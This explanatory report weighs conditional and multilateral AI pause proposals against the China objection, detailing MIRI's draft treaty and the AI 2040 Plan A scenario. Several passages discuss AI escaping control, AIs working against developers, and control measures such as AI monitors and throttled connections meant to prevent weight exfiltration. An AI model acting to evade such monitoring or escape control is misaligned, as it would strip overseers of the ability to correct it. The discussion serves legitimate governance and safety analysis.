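# Conditional and multilateral AI pauses as an answer to the China objection

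## What is the China objection, and what kinds of conditional pause try to answer it?

A pause on advanced AI is a deliberate halt, by law or by agreement, in developing AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Its supporters fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control. They worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and above all about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. The China objection, a common American reply to calls for a pause, is that China would not stop, so a country that paused would hand it the lead. Several proposals try to answer this objection with a conditional pause, which starts or continues only if a stated condition holds, mainly that China halts too.

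### The argument and its premises

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down. Eleven days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said at an event that “unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach”, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. President Trump said “Whoever wins AI, wins”, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

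The China objection is that the United States should not halt AI development alone, because China would keep going, the United States would lose its lead, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of continuing. This argument does not cover a halt that binds both countries. Against that kind of halt, opponents also claim that China would sign and then cheat.

The strength of the China objection depends mostly on whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk of carrying on. People who agree on every fact about Chinese laboratories can still disagree about the objection because they disagree about that risk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes the fear that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government could build the most powerful technology in history. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement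 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction. They think that developers are not on track to solve the problem of control in time, and a superintelligence that escaped control would disempower its makers along with everyone else, so being first would be worth nothing. Trump, by contrast, calls the warnings “a hoax”.

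It is plausible that China would not stop unprompted, but the signs are mixed on how it would respond if Washington offered a deal. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say both sides of the American debate share the goal of containing China. If the Chinese government agrees with them, it has reason to distrust any American offer. However, according to KDLG's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), Trump announced in November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on “joint guardrails” for AI, though he gave no details.

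China hawks, who put competition with the Chinese state first in policy and distrust agreements with it, are the most likely to claim that China would sign a pause agreement and then cheat. Two versions of this claim appear in reader comments on a post about pausing AI on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. In one, China runs a covert project, hiding AI development from the agreement's inspectors. In the other, it spends the pause building up its chip factories, which the agreement may not forbid, and then attempts a breakout, resuming forbidden development to gain a decisive lead. The United States would resume development at once, but would already have lost much of its advantage.

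Other commenters distrusted Washington. One thought it almost inconceivable that the US military would submit to Chinese inspectors, and could imagine both governments deliberately negotiating weak monitoring so that each could defect. These anonymous comments aren't evidence of what either government intends, but they do show that an agreement that detects covert projects without restricting chip factories would address only half of the worry.

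### What a halt would limit, and how anyone would know

In a training run, developers pass a very large body of data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and training one takes thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power that these chips supply, both for training a model and for running it afterwards. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured by its total number of FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels speculative. If both estimates are right, the American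 run was about eleven times as large.

Many proposals for a pause rely on a compute cap, which is an agreed limit on the size of training runs, on the stock of AI chips, or on the growth of that stock. They target compute because outsiders can count it. Scher and colleagues point out that ideas can cross a border by email, whereas AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier project needs thousands of them. Verification is how each party checks that the others keep their commitments. For a compute cap, this means finding the chips and then establishing what their owners use them for.

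The cap is a proxy for model capability, which is what the parties care about. Algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year, and a limit that looks cautious when the agreement is signed can become loose later. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as the size of training runs, though research is much harder to track than chips.

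### How large is the lead?

The objection assumes that a halt would shrink the American lead, so the size of that lead matters. In June 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He concludes that “every month counts”, a remark that 80,000 Hours quotes.

Measurements are close to his figure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Scher and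 colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The gap may since have begun to widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), an analysis from late November, describes the gap as growing to as much as nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

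Epoch's index dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the American lead to account for this, though that figure is a personal estimate.

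Two further figures from 2026 measure a different gap, the one between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI compared the two for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open model trailed the closed frontier by four months on average. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch instead required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

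In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

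Both figures measure the gap between open and closed models, not the gap between the US and China, and each country produces both kinds. Epoch's table includes open models from OpenAI and Google and closed models from Alibaba. The figures now resemble the US–China gap because the leading open models of 2026 are Chinese, but this has not always been so. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models were only three months behind, less than half the average Chinese lag since 2023, presumably because American companies such as Meta published some of the strongest open models at the time. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

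If the United States paused, its seven-month lead would last seven months, assuming China kept up its present speed. ChinaTalk disputes that assumption. The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half that, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk would add other ways of keeping close, such as buying training data cheaply a few months after an American laboratory has paid full price for it. If Chinese progress depends this much on new American models, an American slowdown would slow China too.

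ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence behind the distillation estimate is scarce. Its claim also covers only slowdowns, meaning limits on what laboratories may use and delays before release, not a complete stop. Under a complete stop, Chinese laboratories could still learn from the American models already on the market until they caught up. After that, they would have no better models to learn from and would advance more slowly. The United States would therefore still lose first place in a long unilateral halt, but perhaps by a smaller margin than the objection suggests.

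No one has said how large a lead would be enough. Amodei's essay says American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. In her account, their worry about China draws on more than AI test scores. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. She replies that electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks. If she is right that the worry is mostly psychological, a wider lead will not by itself make anyone more willing to pause.

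### Why both may race when both would rather stop

Even if both governments think the race is dangerous and would rather both stop than both continue, each has to choose without being sure what the other will do. A government that continues in secret while its rival stops gains a decisive advantage, and one that stops while its rival continues is defeated. Continuing therefore looks like the better choice whatever the rival does, and two governments that reason this way end up in the race that both wanted to avoid. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post that argues for a negotiated slowdown with China, says AI companies are in the same position, since none can slow down alone without losing ground, but all would gain if they slowed down together.

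The reasoning changes if a government fears superintelligence so much that it does not want to win a race to build it, even in secret. Such a government would keep to a halt as long as it was confident that its rival was doing the same, and good verification can provide that confidence. A government that would still prefer to win must also expect that cheating would be discovered and that the penalty would outweigh what it would gain by winning. How much a conditional pause must rely on inspection, and how much on punishment, depends on which description fits Washington and Beijing. Trump's remarks in September 2026 fit the government that wants to win.

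### How China entered the demand

Early calls for a pause did not mention China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter called for all key actors to take part but named no country. In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty whose signatories should include at least the United States and China. Late in 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like, with the United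 States and China leading it. By September 2026 Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in the US Senate to pause advanced AI development, and had called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement, as MeriTalk reported.

### Three kinds of condition

Under an entry condition, the pause does not start until China joins. The United States keeps building, and keeps its lead, until both countries stop, so the charge of unilateral disarmament does not apply. MIRI's draft agreement works this way, as does the plan in Continuations to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. But the race continues during the negotiations, and either government can prolong it by refusing to sign. Even if both sign, Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement against third countries the next closest competitor would catch up, probably within a couple of years.

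A compliance condition concerns how long the halt lasts. Each side keeps to the limits only while the other does, and a violation frees the injured party to resume. This responds directly to the fear of cheating. Its value depends on the response window, which is the time a country has to detect a breakout and respond before losing its position. Plan A, a proposal for mutual limits on computing power, uses this kind of condition. Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD) adds the threat that each side could disable or destroy the other's AI data centres if the other broke the agreement.

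With a danger trigger, governments build the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development now, and use it when AI reaches a threshold of danger. MIRI calls this capacity an off switch. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty also relies on a trigger, since its signatories would halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. A sceptical government can accept a trigger more easily than an immediate halt because it gives up little at the outset. The difficulty is that rivals must later agree that AI has reached the threshold while there is still time to act.

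A proposal can combine these conditions. For example, a treaty that takes effect only if China signs it will normally also lapse if China breaks it. The table classifies proposals by their main condition.

| Condition | When development stops | Main proposals | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | When China joins | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues; data-centre limit in Continuations | The race continues until both sign |
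| Compliance | For as long as China keeps to the limits | Plan A; MACD | The lead may have shrunk by the time a violation comes to light |
| Danger trigger | When AI reaches a set level of danger | MIRI's off switch; Conditional AI Safety Treaty | The parties may recognise the danger too late |

Some prominent proposals fall outside the table. The Sanders bill, as MeriTalk describes it, would hold back development until safeguards are in place, regardless of what China does. Sanders calls separately for an international agreement. Amodei would have democracies slow down as far as their lead allows without waiting for Beijing's consent, while also seeking negotiations with China. ChinaTalk goes further and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

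## How would a treaty to halt frontier AI work?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote their proposal as a treaty text that sets out what each government would have to do. The team released the draft in November 2025, and it appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Each of the fifteen articles has notes that give reasons and cite precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control. They offer the text as an example for negotiators to rework and call its numbers best guesses.

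Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy superintelligence, or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, so the ban also covers work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so an accuser has to prove only that someone exceeded the agreement's limits without authorisation. The article then presumes that they were trying to build superintelligence.

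### Who would run it

The countries that join form a coalition governed by an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Both members must consent to every such decision. Other countries may attend discussions by invitation and suggest amendments, but they cannot vote. The Council can expand later, and its eventual membership is left to negotiation. The proposal favors a small council because it can change the rules quickly, and because these two governments would dominate any AI agreement anyway.

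A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Its divisions track chips and their manufacture, verify how owners use chips, control research, collect information from governments and informants, review new models, and handle administration and legal matters. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Because Council decisions require both members to agree, neither government could remove a Director-General without the other's consent.

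The Technical Body proposes changes to definitions and limits, and either Council member can veto them. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research without prior approval. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. The draft does not settle whether a government could use its general veto before then.

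### What developers could still train

Article IV caps training compute. Developers may not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model or more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller runs are free of oversight.

The cap is far below the present frontier. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took 66 times as much compute as the cap allows and Kimi K2.5 almost six times as much. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

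MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do rather than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Their follow-up post, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, likewise bases the thresholds on uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model would need. A low cap also leaves some margin in case better algorithms reduce that amount.

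To get permission for a medium-sized training run, a developer must give the Technical Body its code, access to its training data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body can order a stop if the model starts to look dangerous. The Technical Body can also exempt activities such as medical tools, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above the cap, unless the US or China objects.

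Under the draft, companies could keep running the models they already had. The draft treats this as safe because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement dates from August 2025 and is probably the most outdated part. The draft also says that once a model can automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control what people use it for as well as what they train, which would mean more intrusive monitoring.

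### How far could a small cluster get?

A limit on FLOP would be hard to enforce if developers could train in places that nobody monitors. Article V therefore requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the Technical Body. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips into shared facilities and use them remotely.

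Each country has 120 days to find and register its clusters, and must update the register every 90 days. The paper's own timetable covers clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but it allows two years for the smallest. During that time, a cluster of 20 or 50 chips could easily escape attention.

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip line to fit the training limits. Their numbers show how long an undeclared cluster of that size would need to reach the cap:

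1. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI training, it performs about twice as many, or 1.98 × 10¹⁵.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The authors assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. This leaves about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
3. Sixteen chips together perform 16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.
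4. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶), or about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds. This is 731 days, or two years.

The cluster would reach the 10²² monitoring threshold in 7.3 days. Using 16-bit numbers would double every figure. The table applies the same assumptions to other cluster sizes. Each figure in its post-training column is a tenth of the figure in the last column.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (training limit) |
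|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The 16-chip line works well against anyone who wants to train a new frontier model in secret. After two years, they would have used less compute than went into many models already public in 2025, and a run the size of GPT-5's would take about 132 years. The line works less well against post-training. A cluster small enough to escape declaration could exceed the post-training limit in ten weeks, starting from one of the many strong models that anyone can download. According to the paper, the line might have to drop to eight chips, which would only double the time.

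### Chip factories and research

Article VI partly addresses the fear that China would spend a pause building chip factories. The Technical Body would track new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Any sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both governments, so Washington could keep blocking sales to China. The Council may also cap annual production of AI chips to stop a country from stockpiling them before a breakout, but the draft does not require a cap, and China would have to agree to one.

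Most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty alongside Beijing. One proposal is to copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Article VIII restricts research because a limit on compute alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as good as GPT-5 about four years after GPT-5's release. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary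 progress.

The restrictions cover research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better designs or manufacturing processes for AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and Article IX obliges each country to set up an agency that penalises offenders. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance general abilities.

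The limits on chip research would hit China harder. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Chinese manufacturers are trying to catch up, and a freeze would leave them behind. This should reassure China hawks, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse the article or to ask for something in return.

### What binds before China joins, and what the vetoes do

The draft has no article that states when it enters into force. MIRI's *Summary* describes it as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other nations join later. Its institutions could not work without China, because the Council would lack one of its two members and no medium-sized training run could get the second signature it needs. So nothing in the text obliges an American company to stop until China joins. A real treaty would have to state this condition, and an American negotiator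 would surely insist on it.

Scher and colleagues list interim steps. The two governments could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals, open a hotline, track chips at home and warn each other of very large training runs. Washington could take some of these steps alone, but none of them limits training, so the race would continue. Scher and colleagues argue that delay is dangerous because chips spread, governments may build secret facilities, and nobody can tell in advance which training run will go too far.

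Once the agreement is running, either government can block almost any change to it, including a change to the compute cap. If algorithms improved in spite of the research ban, a deadlock over tightening the cap would gradually weaken the halt. But a medium-sized training run cannot start without both sides' signatures, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model far smaller than those it already sells.

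The veto also covers inspections. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both Council members, so a government with a covert project could block the visit that would expose it. It could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. The other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, though Article XII would let it act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council. Even so, the veto is a serious weakness in a design meant to reassure people who expect China to cheat.

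The authors probably accepted it because the alternative would be harder for either government to sign. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes that alternative. It has the same compute and chip limits and nearly the same withdrawal terms, but it gives power to a new International Superintelligence Agency. All member states vote in a general conference. The agency's council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and it decides most questions by majority, including whether to inspect a suspected site.

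Under the book's draft, neither China nor the United States could block an inspection on its territory with its own vote, and a coalition of other countries could outvote both on the compute cap. The draft is easier on developers in one respect, since a medium-sized run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days. The later draft gives each of the two powers more control over what happens to it but less certainty about what the other is doing. The United States might well prefer the later draft, since it is unlikely to submit its data centres to a majority vote.

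### Leaving the agreement

The agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a country may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula borrowed from older arms treaties. It must give twelve months' notice, during which it must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains a legitimate target for action if it tries to build superintelligence.

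These terms go further than the precedents that Scher and colleagues found. They are meant to stop a country from joining, building up its chip industry and then withdrawing with it intact. They might work for a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry as a condition of leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

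The draft also contains no clause that lets one side resume development because the other has cheated. The response to a violation is to stop the violator, which follows from the authors' view that nobody would gain by building superintelligence first. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than a loss of control would want the right to resume. The authors do expect the question to come up, and write that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

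### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Inspections could expose secrets, the world would lose benefits that more capable AI might bring, governments could abuse the new controls, and industry and financial markets would lose money.

Proponents of a treaty offer little reassurance about the American lead beyond the argument that a race is worse for everyone. The United States would not lose its lead immediately, because American companies could still run their existing models on their larger stock of chips. But it would lose the chance to turn a lead of several months into a decisive one, which is what people who raise the China objection want to protect.

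The proposed inspection rules are meant to limit leaks. Staff of the Technical Body would see training data only under supervision, inspectors could not carry storage devices out of a facility, and sensitive military sites could rely more on automated monitoring than on foreign visitors. The proposal acknowledges that special treatment for some sites might look unfair and weaken support for the agreement.

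They allow existing models, specialised tools and new chips, to keep as much of AI's benefit as possible. They considered a stricter plan that would destroy AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others far longer to respond. They rejected the stricter plan because they believe governments can monitor chips well enough, and because the chips are useful. Their choice leaves less time to respond to a violation but reduces the economic loss.

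The treaty carries an authoritarian risk because it would concentrate AI hardware, monitor training and keep track of researchers. The paper argues that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it with hardly any public oversight. It adds that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. The comparison between the two risks is fair if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, the treaty would create the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never occur.

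Their case for accepting all of these drawbacks rests on a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they take from surveys and public statements. They argue that nuclear power regulators require strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The argument is much weaker for anyone who puts the risk well below 10%.

### Does the treaty have an exit plan?

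The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that an agreement built for a long halt can always end early. They suggest conditions for lifting it:

- a research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in keeping AI under control
- broad agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence
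- strong protection against misuse
- a single, globally monitored project to build it

None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Formally, the halt ends when the two Council members agree to raise the limits or amend the text.

Supporters of Plan A, the rival design based on mutual limits on computing power, complain that the treaty therefore has no exit plan. They also say it would slow the research that could make an exit possible, because safety researchers need capable models to experiment on and to assist them, and the draft would prevent anyone from training better ones. One supporter reports that such agreements often broke down in war games. These critics argue that if a halt is likely to collapse, its parties should do as much safety research as they can while it lasts. They would keep scaling up to the most powerful AI that people can confidently control.

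Defenders of the treaty reply that it creates a body with authority to change the rules. Once researchers can present a convincing safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe to build, the body can approve it. In the meantime, a government laboratory that needed more compute for safety experiments could ask the body for it. The defenders think anything more specific would be guesswork and should be decided later by people who know more.

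The critics answer that a body approving new systems one safety case at a time would be following something close to Plan A. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about what evidence should be enough for approval. The critics would accept a safety case that relies on control, meaning safeguards that hold even if the AI works against its developers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident in such safeguards. They also expect an AI good enough to solve the hardest safety problems to be dangerous to build.

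The treaty provides a way to end the halt, as its defenders say, but it gives neither government a reason to agree to do so. A country that gained from the halt could withhold its consent, or demand concessions on trade or Taiwan in return, even after most experts were satisfied. Writing the conditions for ending the halt into the articles would leave the veto in place, but a government that used it would have to explain which condition remained unmet.

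## How would mutual limits on computing power work?

Plan A calls for counting and inspecting chips much as the treaty does, but its aim is to slow AI development rather than halt it indefinitely. Both countries would keep building more capable models at an agreed pace, and each could see what the other was doing. How much this restrains either country depends on what counts toward the compute cap.

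### Three things a cap can limit

A cap on the size of a training run, like MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, restricts how much compute can go into one model. Companies can still train as many models as they like within the limit, improve their algorithms, buy more chips and run their existing models. If the cap lapses, whoever has bought the most chips can move fastest.

A cap on a country's total stock of chips limits how much AI work it can do, and so how fast it could go in a breakout. But owners can still use the chips for whatever they like. At the utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, a country with a million H100s would need about 19 hours to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5, if it could use them all to train one model. A stock cap therefore needs a rule about use as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, suggests that companies might have to use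 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed him.

A cap on growth lets both countries keep adding chips, but more slowly. This is easier to accept because neither has to give anything up, but equal growth rates preserve the existing imbalance. If the United States starts with ten times as much compute as China and both double their stock every year, the United States will still have ten times as much after five years. Continuations proposes a cap of this kind, in the form of a limit on new data centres.

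Plan A uses each kind of limit at some stage. It first stops all new training runs, then puts the chip supply under joint control, and later limits how fast computing power can grow.

### From the deal to the restart

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American research nonprofit, presents Plan A as a year-by-year story, which it describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. The United States makes good decisions throughout, while other countries pursue their own interests and try to thwart it when that benefits them, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

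Accounts of the plan differ on when AI development pauses, mainly because it pauses twice. Semafor describes a temporary pause on frontier research, while Rodriguez and Cox put the pause in the mid-2030s. The scenario's own chapters, which Hamamoto sets out in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), settle the order:

| Year | Training of new models | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Stops | The United States and China make a deal, owners declare their chips, and most other countries join |
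| 2030 | Restarts under common rules | The members agree on four principles |
| 2030–2035 | Continues slowly, up to the level of top human experts | Compute and the economy grow very fast |
| 2035 | Stops short of anything more capable | Researchers use the AIs they have to work on safety |
| 2040 | Resumes, towards superintelligence | Regulators loosen their requirements |

The first pause lasts about a year and the second about five. Alexander allows roughly ten years for the second, although he also says humans start handing over control around 2040.

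In 2029 an American president proposes the deal and China accepts. Chinese leaders also fear job losses and rogue AI, and they worry about what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first. As Alexander points out, a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie. American companies keep building until China agrees, so at this stage the plan is conditional on China's agreement.

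According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now favours a different order, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. Like ChinaTalk, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too. If he is wrong, China could pull ahead while American companies are held back, which is the risk at the centre of the China objection.

Under Plan A, once both governments have agreed, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them publicly. Each unit equals the computing power of one H100 chip, and 10,000 of them cost about $100 million. Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales, analysts from many countries compare the two lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other. Within a year, the accounting covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. MIRI's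 draft covers any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Plan A can probably tolerate a much higher threshold because it predicts that permitted AI will stay ahead of anything a hidden cluster could produce.

Companies may keep running their existing models during the first pause. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres that are meant to show that nobody is training a new model. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. That confidence depends on inspection technology that Alexander says would take a year or two to get ready.

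The chips then have to go into licensed data centres, which Alexander calls whitesites, that auditors from the other country may inspect. Owners move their existing chips into these sites, and auditors also check that chip designers and factories send new chips only to licensed customers. The member countries form a Consortium in which they can all check what the others are doing. It isn't a global regulator, since each country still regulates its own companies.

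Training restarts in 2030 under a ceiling on model capability that the two countries raise together. Existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still do the training. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take “maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year”. Even at that pace, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. Permit fees help fund a dividend for American adults, many of whom lose their jobs to AI.

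In the scenario, the Consortium stops training more capable AIs in 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field. The premise is that people can still get useful work out of AIs at this level without trusting them. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them, and human monitors would investigate anything suspicious. Alexander says these precautions would fail against a true superintelligence, which is why nobody builds one yet.

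Researchers spend the second pause on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend, with help from a huge number of expert-level AIs. If they don't solve the problem, the pause can continue indefinitely. Plan A therefore has the exit condition that its supporters think MIRI's treaty lacks, although somebody must still judge when researchers have met it. A mistake in 2040 would be permanent, because by then people would be handing so much to the AIs that they could no longer shut them down.

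### What the four principles ask of each country

The Consortium's rules for 2030 onwards follow four principles:

- **Buy time.** The members slow down whenever they need to in order to be highly confident that AI is safe.
- **Total research transparency.** Companies make almost all their AI research public, while customers' use of AI remains private.
- **Diffuse AI broadly.** Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier, so that no small group controls the most capable systems.
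- **Reversibility.** The members make sure that they can undo most of the progress if the deal fails.

Kokotajlo says the third principle follows from the first two, since slower progress and published methods would let other countries catch up without help. The plan is meant to end the American lead, and China hawks complain that this strengthens China. Part of Kokotajlo's answer is that Americans have their own reasons not to want a monopoly on superintelligence, because a president could use it to become a dictator at home, which would hardly be possible with nuclear weapons.

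The Consortium tries to make AI better mainly by using more compute because this is easier to reverse. A government can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked. The drawback is a compute overhang. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that, if the deal broke down, the extra chips would make the new race much faster. *Plan A* relies on MACD to have those chips destroyed first.

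### How much compute would there be, and whose?

If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the world has about 280 million of them in 2029. By 2034 the scenario has 60 billion, more than 200 times as many. The stock nearly triples each year, so Plan A's limits still allow rapid growth.

The shares in the scenario also change a great deal:

| | Share of world compute before the deal | Share in 2040 |
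|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Others | 12% | 45% |

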